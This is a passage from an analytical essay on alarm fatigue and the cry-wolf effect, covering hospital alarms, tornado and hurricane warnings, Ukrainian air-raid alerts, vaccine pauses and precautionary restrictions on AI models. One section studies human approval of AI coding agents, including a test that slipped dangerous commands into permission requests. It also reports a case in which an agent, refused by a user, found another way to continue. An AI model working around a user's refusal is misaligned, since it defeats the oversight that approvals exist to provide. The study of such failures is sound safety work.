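Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them, and the evidence on responses is weaker. They mention a patient who died after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators attributed the death partly to alarm fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and classes the effects as mainly negative in 30. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off. But *Clinical Alarms in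 a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and that researchers do not agree on how to measure fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. Such a small survey could easily miss a modest difference, and tired nurses may have cut their hours.

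Responding slowly may also be sensible. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse there who waited 30 seconds would usually find that the alarm had stopped, but waiting would also delay help for a baby who needed it.

In medicine, the most direct attempt to separate the explanations is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). It examined three and a half years of records of computer alerts shown to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in clinics in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

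Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of them would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, which left almost no room for a decline, and the link between repetition and acceptance of these warnings was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

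Seeing more patients made no difference to clinicians' responses, which counts against the idea that they were simply too busy. To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance peaked early and then declined. Only a reminder to vaccinate older patients against flu showed this pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

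Overload and adjustment are harder to tell apart in these results. Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones, so clinicians who ignored them may have been overwhelmed or may have learned that repeats are rarely useful. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. Clinicians who dismissed the first drug warning for a patient dismissed 99.9% of the repeats. Extra reminders may also lower the acceptance rate partly through arithmetic. A clinician with time to act on only one reminder per visit would accept the only reminder when there was one, half when there were two and a third when there were three, without becoming less attentive.

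Changes in override rates (the share of alerts that staff dismiss) can mislead in the same way. After a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86%. The removal alone could produce this drop, without any recovery from fatigue. If the pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, while treating those alerts the same as before.

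A randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text is better evidence for overload. With each additional message per week, the odds that recipients remembered the content fell by 41%. The messages didn't have to be false to have this effect. However, an influential review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

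### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

People act when an alarm sounds and get on with other work when it doesn't. Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, called the first response compliance and the second reliance. He argued that compliance should depend on how often an alarm is true (one minus the false-alarm ratio), and reliance on how often there is no danger when the alarm is silent.

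Most of Finley's tornado alarms were false, but 2,680 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, or 99.1%, were correct. A farmer could reasonably doubt Finley's warnings and still relax when he gave none. In theory, then, false alarms should weaken only compliance with warnings, and misses should weaken only reliance on their absence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the student had to press a key when it did. Some students had no alarm. Others had an alarm that was perfect, gave many false alarms, or missed most failures. The two faulty alarms were each wrong in 32 of the 80 trials.

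| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Response time when a failure set off the alarm | Detection ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect one, and longer than students with no alarm at all. But they still responded to 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they seem to have checked the gauge before pressing the key. Overall, 56% of the alarms were true, and the students responded to about two-thirds of them all. They did better than blind matching, which would have meant responding to 56% of the alarms at random, because they could tell many of the true alarms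 from the false ones.

As the theory predicts, misses did not slow the response to true alarms. But false alarms also weakened reliance. Even while the alarm was silent, students who had experienced many false alarms were worse at keeping the target in place than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. The evidence is good for the gauge task but weaker for the joystick task, where the results for the two faulty alarms did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

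The comparison is also uneven, because the false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone system sounded in only eight. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the interruptions themselves could have drawn attention away from the joystick, in which case overload would partly explain the result. Misses did little harm because the students could see the failures for themselves, and they caught about 95% of those that the alarm missed. The operator of an AI system may have no similar way to see a dangerous ability that no test has detected.

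*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reduced this imbalance. Sixty students in Israel searched blurred images for the digit 3, and saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" before each image. The two cues were equally visible, and students learned after each image whether they had been right. When the green cue became less accurate, students followed the red one as much as before. They relied on the green cue when 95% of red cues were correct. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, they stopped relying on the green cue too, although 90% of green cues were still correct.

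The students would have scored better by following the cues, so their distrust was excessive. Similarly, if a company issues many false warnings about its AI models, its customers may also stop believing it when it says a model is safe, even if those assurances have been very reliable.

False alarms harm other work in some experiments but not in others. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots performed a task like flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby aircraft. When more of the warnings were false, the pilots complied less and did better at the flying task. They may have shifted their attention to it from the warnings. Dixon's students instead gave more attention to checking.

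### Air traffic control

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, who, unlike laboratory participants, can cause a collision. At five American facilities, they examined radar tracks around 497 real conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close. The tracks showed whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long this took and whether the aircraft came too close.

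Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Air traffic controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to leave a true alert unanswered, no slower to respond and no more likely to let aircraft come too close together. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

Controllers did not respond less at facilities where a smaller share of alerts were true, which is a serious counterexample to the idea that false alarms inevitably wear people down. They would have responded less there if they had matched their response rate to that share. The result fits the threshold rule well. When about half of the alerts are true and a miss could kill hundreds of people, a controller should respond to all of them, whether the true share is 40% or 70%. Controllers also watch the same aircraft on radar, so an alert is a second source of information about a situation they may already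 have noticed.

But a comparison of five facilities can miss a moderate effect, and false alerts can be much more common elsewhere. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route facilities were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes the worst case, a West African system that produced about one conflict alert a day. Experts judged 313 of its 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. The American results are weak evidence of how people respond when almost every alarm is false, and the regulator's alerts, 97% of them false, are closer to the West African case.

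### Approving the actions of AI agents

Permission requests from AI agents are a new kind of alarm. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, may ask permission before each command. Most commands are harmless, but an occasional one could delete files or leak a password. Several researchers and companies now use the term "approval fatigue" for the effect of having to answer hundreds of these requests.

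The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they have not stopped paying attention altogether. But they usually reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

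In a controlled test, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they were told was a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

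The decline is consistent with fatigue, but it explains little of the overall failure. If the testers had stayed as careful as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, compared with the 86% they actually approved. Most testers approved the command before a long session could have tired them. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from earlier work, found the requests hard to read, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

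The test also does not identify the cause of the decline. By the fiftieth request, a tester has seen the same kind of box 50 times, spent effort on each one and found them all harmless, so habituation, overload and adjustment all predict less care. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who click fastest. The company was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A neutral replication could randomize the number of earlier requests and make some of them visibly dangerous, to test whether people stay alert when they sometimes have something to catch.

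Data from ordinary use are even harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's own account, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in, rather than simply becoming careless. In Meyer's terms, they rely more on the absence of an alarm but also check for problems themselves.

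Some approvals that look like fatigue come from requests that nobody could judge well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request displayed a command without showing what it would do to the files. More attention would not have helped much in such cases, because a request to run a routine-looking setup script, for example, does not show the code inside it.

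Refusing a request can also seem pointless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent found another way to continue. The study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and should not be taken as a sign of growing trust.

### From alert queues to public restrictions

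These findings apply most directly to the invented company's security staff, who review a queue of automatic flags. They see the same kind of alert many times a day, have limited time, and soon learn roughly how many flags are false. All three explanations could apply to them. The company can measure the problem as Anthropic did, by slipping known dangerous cases into the queue and counting how many the staff catch. The air traffic results give some reason to hope that staff will stay responsive if a fair share of flags are true and they have another way to check them.

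Governments and customers are in a different position. A minister who heard two warnings about AI a year would need more than 90 years to hear as many as sound at one intensive-care bed in a day. Habituation and overload are unlikely to explain a weak response to so few warnings, unless warnings from many other sources add to them. The minister also gets little of the feedback that Dixon's students received after every trial, because the finding on a restricted model may arrive months later or remain inconclusive. Without that feedback, people can't accurately learn a source's false-alarm ratio.

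People who see only a few restrictions can still come to trust the source less, and a single benign finding may be enough if they took the restriction to mean near-certain danger. Because this loss of trust doesn't require repeated false alarms, it is the most plausible way for a few public restrictions to weaken later warnings. The evidence for it has to come from people who rarely receive warnings, such as residents in the path of a hurricane.

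## Do publics and officials stop heeding warnings after false alarms?

Much of the worry about false alarms in public life goes back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In experiments collected in a 1984 book, he told people to expect something frightening, such as an electric shock, and then called it off. When he threatened them again, they reacted with less fear.

Breznitz measured fear through bodily signs such as heart rate, but a slower heart rate doesn't necessarily mean that someone has stopped believing a warning. In a related experiment, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable electric shock. Half of them also did a stressful task, which ended thirty seconds before the shock was due. Their heart rates then indicated less fear than the other group's, apparently because the end of the task relaxed them, although the shock was equally certain for both groups.

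People can also act on a warning without feeling afraid. A resident who has lived through several hurricane warnings may feel calm and still board up the windows. Researchers have to study responses to real warnings to find out whether false alarms change what people do.

### What people do when tornado warnings are often false

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which gives researchers many cases to study. The rate was similar in 1884, when 72% of Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts were false alarms.

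In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The result held when Simmons and Sutter drew the areas differently or counted false alarms over a different period.

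This is the largest effect in the tornado research, and it concerns deaths, the outcome that matters most, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. In some areas, rain or trees may hide storms, making them harder to forecast and to escape. False alarms and deaths could then both be higher there even if everyone took every warning seriously.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of 17 severe-weather events, most of which produced a tornado. They completed 804 interviews and compared what people had done with the share of tornado warnings in their county that had been false over three years. For each ten-point rise in that share, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather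 than doing nothing were about 39% lower. If 80 in 100 people act in a county where half of the warnings are false, an 18% drop in the odds means about 77 would act where 60% are false.

Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct quantitative evidence that the false-alarm ratio affects protective behaviour, but urged significant caution in interpreting it. One reason for caution is that 17 events provide at most 17 different county ratios, regardless of how many people were surveyed. The events also ranged from no tornado to some of the most violent tornadoes, but the statistical model did not include storm strength. People have less reason to shelter from weak storms, which may also be common where many warnings are false. Each county's ratio also included the year of the event, so the two surveyed warnings that proved false could have raised their own counties' ratios.

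In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a much larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find this effect. They surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to five years of warnings in their counties. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken physical action, such as sheltering or collecting supplies.

Lim and colleagues' results conflict with the telephone interviews, and not simply because they failed to detect a small effect. They ran the analysis on two separate groups, and from their published significance levels we can calculate how large a decline each could have missed. At the 95% confidence level, a ten-point rise in the ratio could have reduced the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one group and 6% in the other. Both are well short of the 18% fall in the telephone interviews.

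Several differences between the studies could explain this. The telephone interviews covered counties from Colorado to the Bronx, while in the southeastern survey the average false-alarm ratio was 87–88%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. A few more false alarms may make little difference where almost all warnings are already false. In the telephone study, people who only looked for more information also counted as having acted, and the questions were about an event in the past month. The questions in the southeastern survey were about an earlier tornado, with no such time limit, so some participants may have misremembered what they did.

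### How often people think warnings are false

False alarms can only reduce people's trust in warnings if people notice them, and few people seem to. Trainor and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. About 65% of people answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the counties. Participants in the southeastern survey estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates were unrelated to their own counties' records.

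One reason is that nobody announces that a tornado warning was false. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone interviews, 41% described it as a justified warning of something that then failed to happen, and 35% as a warning given without good reason. A few said that false alarms don't exist. Someone in the first group may see no tornado after a warning and conclude only that forecasting is difficult. Similarly, the customer in the earlier example should lose little confidence in a company that had said "5%".

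In the telephone interviews, the true false alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but their perception of how often false alarms occurred did not. People may remember a night spent in the basement for nothing without estimating how often that happens, or they may follow neighbours who have stopped sheltering. Alternatively, the link between the true ratio and protective action may not be causal.

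In the southeastern survey, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought warnings were more accurate. People who follow the weather closely probably hear more warnings, remember more false ones and prepare more readily, which would explain the apparent contradiction. If so, issuing more false alarms would not make anyone safer. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found less sheltering among people who perceived a higher false alarm ratio.

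Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied whether warning errors affect behaviour by changing trust. According to summaries by Trainor and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues, both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. This fits the cry-wolf effect well, but people only reported how they would respond.

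The telephone interviews allow a rough check of each step. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio trusted their local weather providers slightly less. The correlation was −0.12, so the ratio accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in trust. But people with more trust were hardly more likely to have sheltered (a correlation of 0.02). Trust may have been high enough almost everywhere that differences in it had little effect, or people may have looked outside and decided for themselves.

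Taken together, the tornado results depend heavily on what researchers measure:

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Reported action, past month | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's own impression | Reported action, past month | No clear difference |
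| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio | Reported action, past tornado | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | People's own impression | Reported action, past tornado | Slightly more action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | False alarms and misses | Trust and intended response | Less trust, weaker intentions |

People's predictions of their own reactions are also mixed. In the southeastern survey, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of it and 38% said they would second-guess it. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. When Lim and colleagues asked why people had not acted in the past, 459 said they had doubted the alert, while 868 said earlier experience had indicated they were not in danger. Some of the second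 group may have learned this from false alarms without blaming the forecaster.

### Two hurricanes in one summer

Hurricanes allow a more direct test, because the same people can receive two similar warnings within weeks. In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both seemed to be heading for South Carolina, and the governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead.

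Less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran, the geographer Kirstin Dow and her colleague Susan Cutter were interviewing coastal residents in two South Carolina towns, mostly outside large shops. They completed 271 interviews. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reported that 42% of residents had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and about three-quarters had made the same decision both times. Another 21% said they would not leave for a future hurricane, but only a few of them blamed false alarms. Most of the residents who would not leave thought their home was safe, and 81% of them had stayed for both storms.

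One unnecessary evacuation clearly did not stop people from leaving again. But Fran was the stronger storm, so more people would be expected to leave for it. The false alarm could have reduced evacuation for Fran from 70% to 60%, and the survey would still show a rise from 42%. Dow's better evidence is the reasons people gave for their decisions, though people do not always know why they act.

Less reassuringly, the survey also found that residents rarely named officials as their most reliable source. Between 15% and 18% named the Weather Channel, while only 6–8% named the governor's office. Among those who said leaving would depend on the circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. They wanted to know the storm's strength and path, and the chance of a direct hit or a flood.

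Dow concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility, even though the false alarms had little influence on evacuation. The loss of credibility is doubtful because the survey didn't measure it before Bertha. Television forecasts and the internet were giving people more ways to judge storms themselves, and residents might have preferred these to the governor even if Bertha had hit. Still, people can keep responding to a danger while paying less attention to the officials who warn of it. South Carolina residents could watch the storm on television, but most customers of an AI company have no equivalent way to check a suspected danger, so a loss of trust in the company might affect their behaviour more.

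The governor ordered nearly the same evacuation for Hurricane Fran as for Hurricane Bertha, so one false alarm did not visibly make him hesitate. This is only a small piece of evidence about officials. A governor would face heavy blame for failing to order an evacuation before a hurricane hit, but an official who failed to act on an uncertain warning about AI might not.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

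The surveys all depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, avoided this problem by using location data from about 17 million mobile devices, around 60% of those in the country. They examined 3,256 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022, comparing how far devices moved in the ten minutes before each alert and in the thirty minutes after it.

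After an alert, people moved sharply in the spring but much less from July to September. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. The first was that people had found better ways to shelter. If more people were going down to a basement, their phones should have lost height after an alert. Phones did lose height early in the war, but they hardly changed height in the later months. People might also have been staying indoors with two walls between themselves and the street, as the government had advised, but the decline was almost the same among devices that were at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert.

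The second possible explanation for the declining response was false alarms, meaning alerts not followed by an attack in that place at that time. Van Dijcke and colleagues split alerts by whether the recent local share of false alarms was above or below the median. The response declined by a similar amount in both groups, regardless of whether they measured that share over the previous three, seven or fourteen days.

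The third explanation was fatigue. People who had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks responded about as strongly as others at the start, but their response fell further as the war went on. The decline is therefore alarm fatigue, but not clearly a cry-wolf effect, because total time under alert predicts it better than whether the alerts were false.

The threshold rule suggests another reason why long exposure might matter. Half of the alerts lasted about an hour or more. One hour in a shelter takes up a family's evening, but by the fiftieth a parent may lose a job or a child may miss out on schooling. The family could then need a higher chance of attack to make sheltering worthwhile, even if it trusted the alerts as much as before. The phone data don't show whether people responded less for this reason, because they were exhausted, or because they had grown used to danger.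 The population also changed as people fled or returned, although Van Dijcke and colleagues found similar daily travel per device through most of the period.

Van Dijcke and colleagues also estimated how many casualties the alerts prevented. They measured how casualties fell when people moved more after an alert, and used this relationship to estimate how many casualties there would have been with less movement. The alerts prevented an estimated 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35–45% of those recorded, or about a quarter to a third of those that would have occurred without the alerts. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they could have avoided a further 8–15% of the recorded casualties, or very roughly 300 to 540 people.

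These figures depend on a statistical link between movement and casualties, and people may have moved more in places that were safer for other reasons. The alerts still seem to have been worthwhile despite the fatigue, because even by the more cautious estimate they prevented at least twice as many casualties as the decline in response caused.

More recent phone data show how easily researchers could mistake other causes of a weaker response for fatigue. The Living Library's *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS* summarises a study of evacuation messages. The first alerts cut the number of phones connected in the area by 80% within an hour and a half, and later messages had smaller effects. Many people had already left after the first message, and those who ignored it may have been less willing to leave from the start, so one would expect a weaker response to later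 messages even if nobody's trust had changed.

### The vaccine pauses of 2021

During a tornado warning, people are asked to protect themselves for an hour, but an operator that restricts an AI system takes away something useful because of a danger that may not exist. The closest parallel to such a restriction is probably the suspension of two Covid-19 vaccines in the spring of 2021.

In March, Germany, France, Italy and several other European countries stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. On 13 April, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because six women, out of nearly seven million people given it, had developed a similar condition. The American pause lasted ten days. Each pause was a shutdown for that vaccine but only a partial restriction on the vaccination programme, because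 other vaccines remained available.

The evidence was weak in the same way as the evidence about many AI dangers. Six cases were too few to show that the vaccine caused the clots, but the clots were rare and severe. Doctors also needed to know that a common treatment for clots could make these worse. The pause gave the agencies time to look for more cases and tell doctors how to treat them.

The danger turned out to be real but rare. By the end of the American pause, the agencies knew of 15 cases in about eight million doses, and they added a warning to the vaccine. European regulators reached a similar conclusion about AstraZeneca's vaccine, and several countries later limited it to older people. The pauses were therefore not false alarms, but people who took them to mean that the vaccines were dangerous for most people might have felt misled when vaccination resumed.

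This limits what we can learn from the pauses about the cry-wolf effect. If fewer people wanted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine afterwards, they may have been reacting to the clots rather than the pause, and younger women had some reason to prefer another vaccine. News of the clots would probably have come out anyway. To judge the effect of the pause itself, we should compare what happened with what would have happened if the agencies had published the same cases but kept the vaccine in use.

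Changes in uptake over time can't provide that comparison. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked at about the time of the pause, but by then many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already received their doses. Comparing countries is better. Britain kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine while its neighbours stopped, and in April began offering younger adults an alternative. But British scientists had developed the vaccine, and millions of people in Britain had already received it without trouble, so the British might have trusted it more than their neighbours did even if their government had paused it too.

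A study of credibility would also have to distinguish loss of confidence in the paused vaccine, in all vaccines and in the agency that ordered the pause. Only loss of confidence in the agency would directly weaken later warnings, and trust in the agency could rise even as confidence in the vaccine fell. Some people who decided to avoid the Johnson & Johnson vaccine may have trusted the agencies more for acting on six cases. Similarly, customers may stop using a restricted AI model because they believe the company's warning.

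### How long the effect lasts, and whether misses are worse

The best estimates of how much false alarms weaken the public's response to warnings range from no detectable effect to a drop of about 18% in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio. Even if the higher estimate is right, most people still respond. In the telephone interviews, a county's false-alarm ratio explained only about 4% of the variation in whether people sheltered. Whether they had a family emergency plan also mattered.

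How long any effect lasts is much less certain. Breznitz's second threats came soon after the first, and Hurricane Fran came about two months after Hurricane Bertha. Tornado researchers typically add up false alarms over several years, which lets them compare places with good and bad records but not tell whether a false alarm matters for a week or a decade. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people after the false alarms stopped.

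The Ukrainian data suggest that a weakened response can recover quickly. On days when the government also issued nationwide warnings of credible threats, people responded about 50% more strongly to local alerts than to similar alerts in the same period. People closer to the front line also responded more. Many people would still act on an alert when they thought the danger was serious. But this was recovery from fatigue during a war, and people who believe a source has misled them may not start heeding its warnings again as readily.

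The evidence on misses is thinner. Misses did little harm to Dixon's students, who could see most of the failures themselves, but a family that gets no tornado warning may learn of the error only when the tornado hits. Ripberger and colleagues found that both kinds of error lowered trust in the weather service, which suggests that a forecaster cannot protect its reputation simply by warning less.

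A miss could damage trust more than a false alarm does, but misses could still do less damage in total because they are rarer. According to Lim and colleagues, American forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten tornadoes, and about three in four warnings are false. For every 100 tornadoes, that gives 30 misses and, if each tornado has its own warning, about 210 false alarms. A miss would therefore have to hurt trust seven times as much as a false alarm for the two to do equal harm overall. A miss that kills people might well hurt trust that much, since newspapers report deadly tornadoes that nobody forecast and ignore false alarms.

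The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing warnings without improving their skill. They now raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, because tornadoes are more likely to kill people where false alarms are common. If Lim and colleagues are right that the false-alarm ratio has little effect on behaviour, the change has exposed people to more tornadoes without warning and gained little in return. Officials may therefore do harm by overestimating the cry-wolf effect as well as by ignoring it.

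The ratio is more extreme for the regulator in the earlier example, which has 255 false alarms and an average of 0.9 misses. A miss would have to reduce trust nearly 300 times as much as a false alarm for the two kinds of error to do equal damage overall. But many cheap restrictions would go almost unnoticed, while a serious attack using a system that the regulator had tested and left unrestricted would be hard to forget.

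## What was found after AI systems were restricted on weak evidence?

The regulator in the earlier example could count its false alarms because the example specified in advance which ten systems were dangerous. A company or government that restricts a real AI system does not have that information. It has to look for the danger afterwards, often in a model that newer ones have already replaced.

Six prominent cases between 2019 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Each outcome below counts as confirmed if later evidence established the suspected danger, and otherwise as benign or inconclusive. Who made the finding also matters, because developers usually know most about their own models but profit when a model turns out to be harmless.

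### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a sentence with several paragraphs of fluent English. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news, spam and abuse. Its evidence was little more than the quality of the model's text. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, while its staff and outside researchers watched for misuse.

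The delay did little harm, mostly to researchers who wanted to study the full model. It also gave limited protection, because in August two young computer scientists published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The developer's finding is firmer than it would have been if the restriction had continued, because anyone could download the model and it did not become a notable tool for propagandists. Still, machine-written text is hard to trace, and stronger models soon gave propagandists better options.

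### Two precautions against biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it had not settled whether the model needed them. Its policy requires these protections if a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability or if the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. It kept the option of loosening the protections on Opus 4 if later tests showed it didn't need them.

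The protections included the filter against weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so stealing a file as large as a model would take a long time. Customers would hardly notice this control. The filter affects them more, but Anthropic aimed it at extended help with weapons, not at single facts that anyone can look up.

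Two months later, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and a computer to carry out tasks. In its *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the rating precautionary. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

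OpenAI's test results gave little sign of a sudden jump in ability. *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch's outside reading of the system card, reported that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3. In August, OpenAI gave its next main model the same precautionary rating, using almost the same words in *GPT-5*. The precaution was becoming a normal condition of release, although nobody had established that the first model needed it.

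### A laboratory test of the biological danger

The best later evidence on both precautions comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Everyone could search the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.

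The models in the trial ran without safety filters. With the filters on, the trial could not have distinguished a harmless model from a dangerous one that the filters made safe.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that interval means a success rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

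Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result is still weak evidence against AI doubling the odds of success. Nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without, and that split is about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubles the odds as if it makes no difference. Someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 5% should lower it to about 2%. In the invented case, 2% would still be four times the probability needed to justify switching off code execution.

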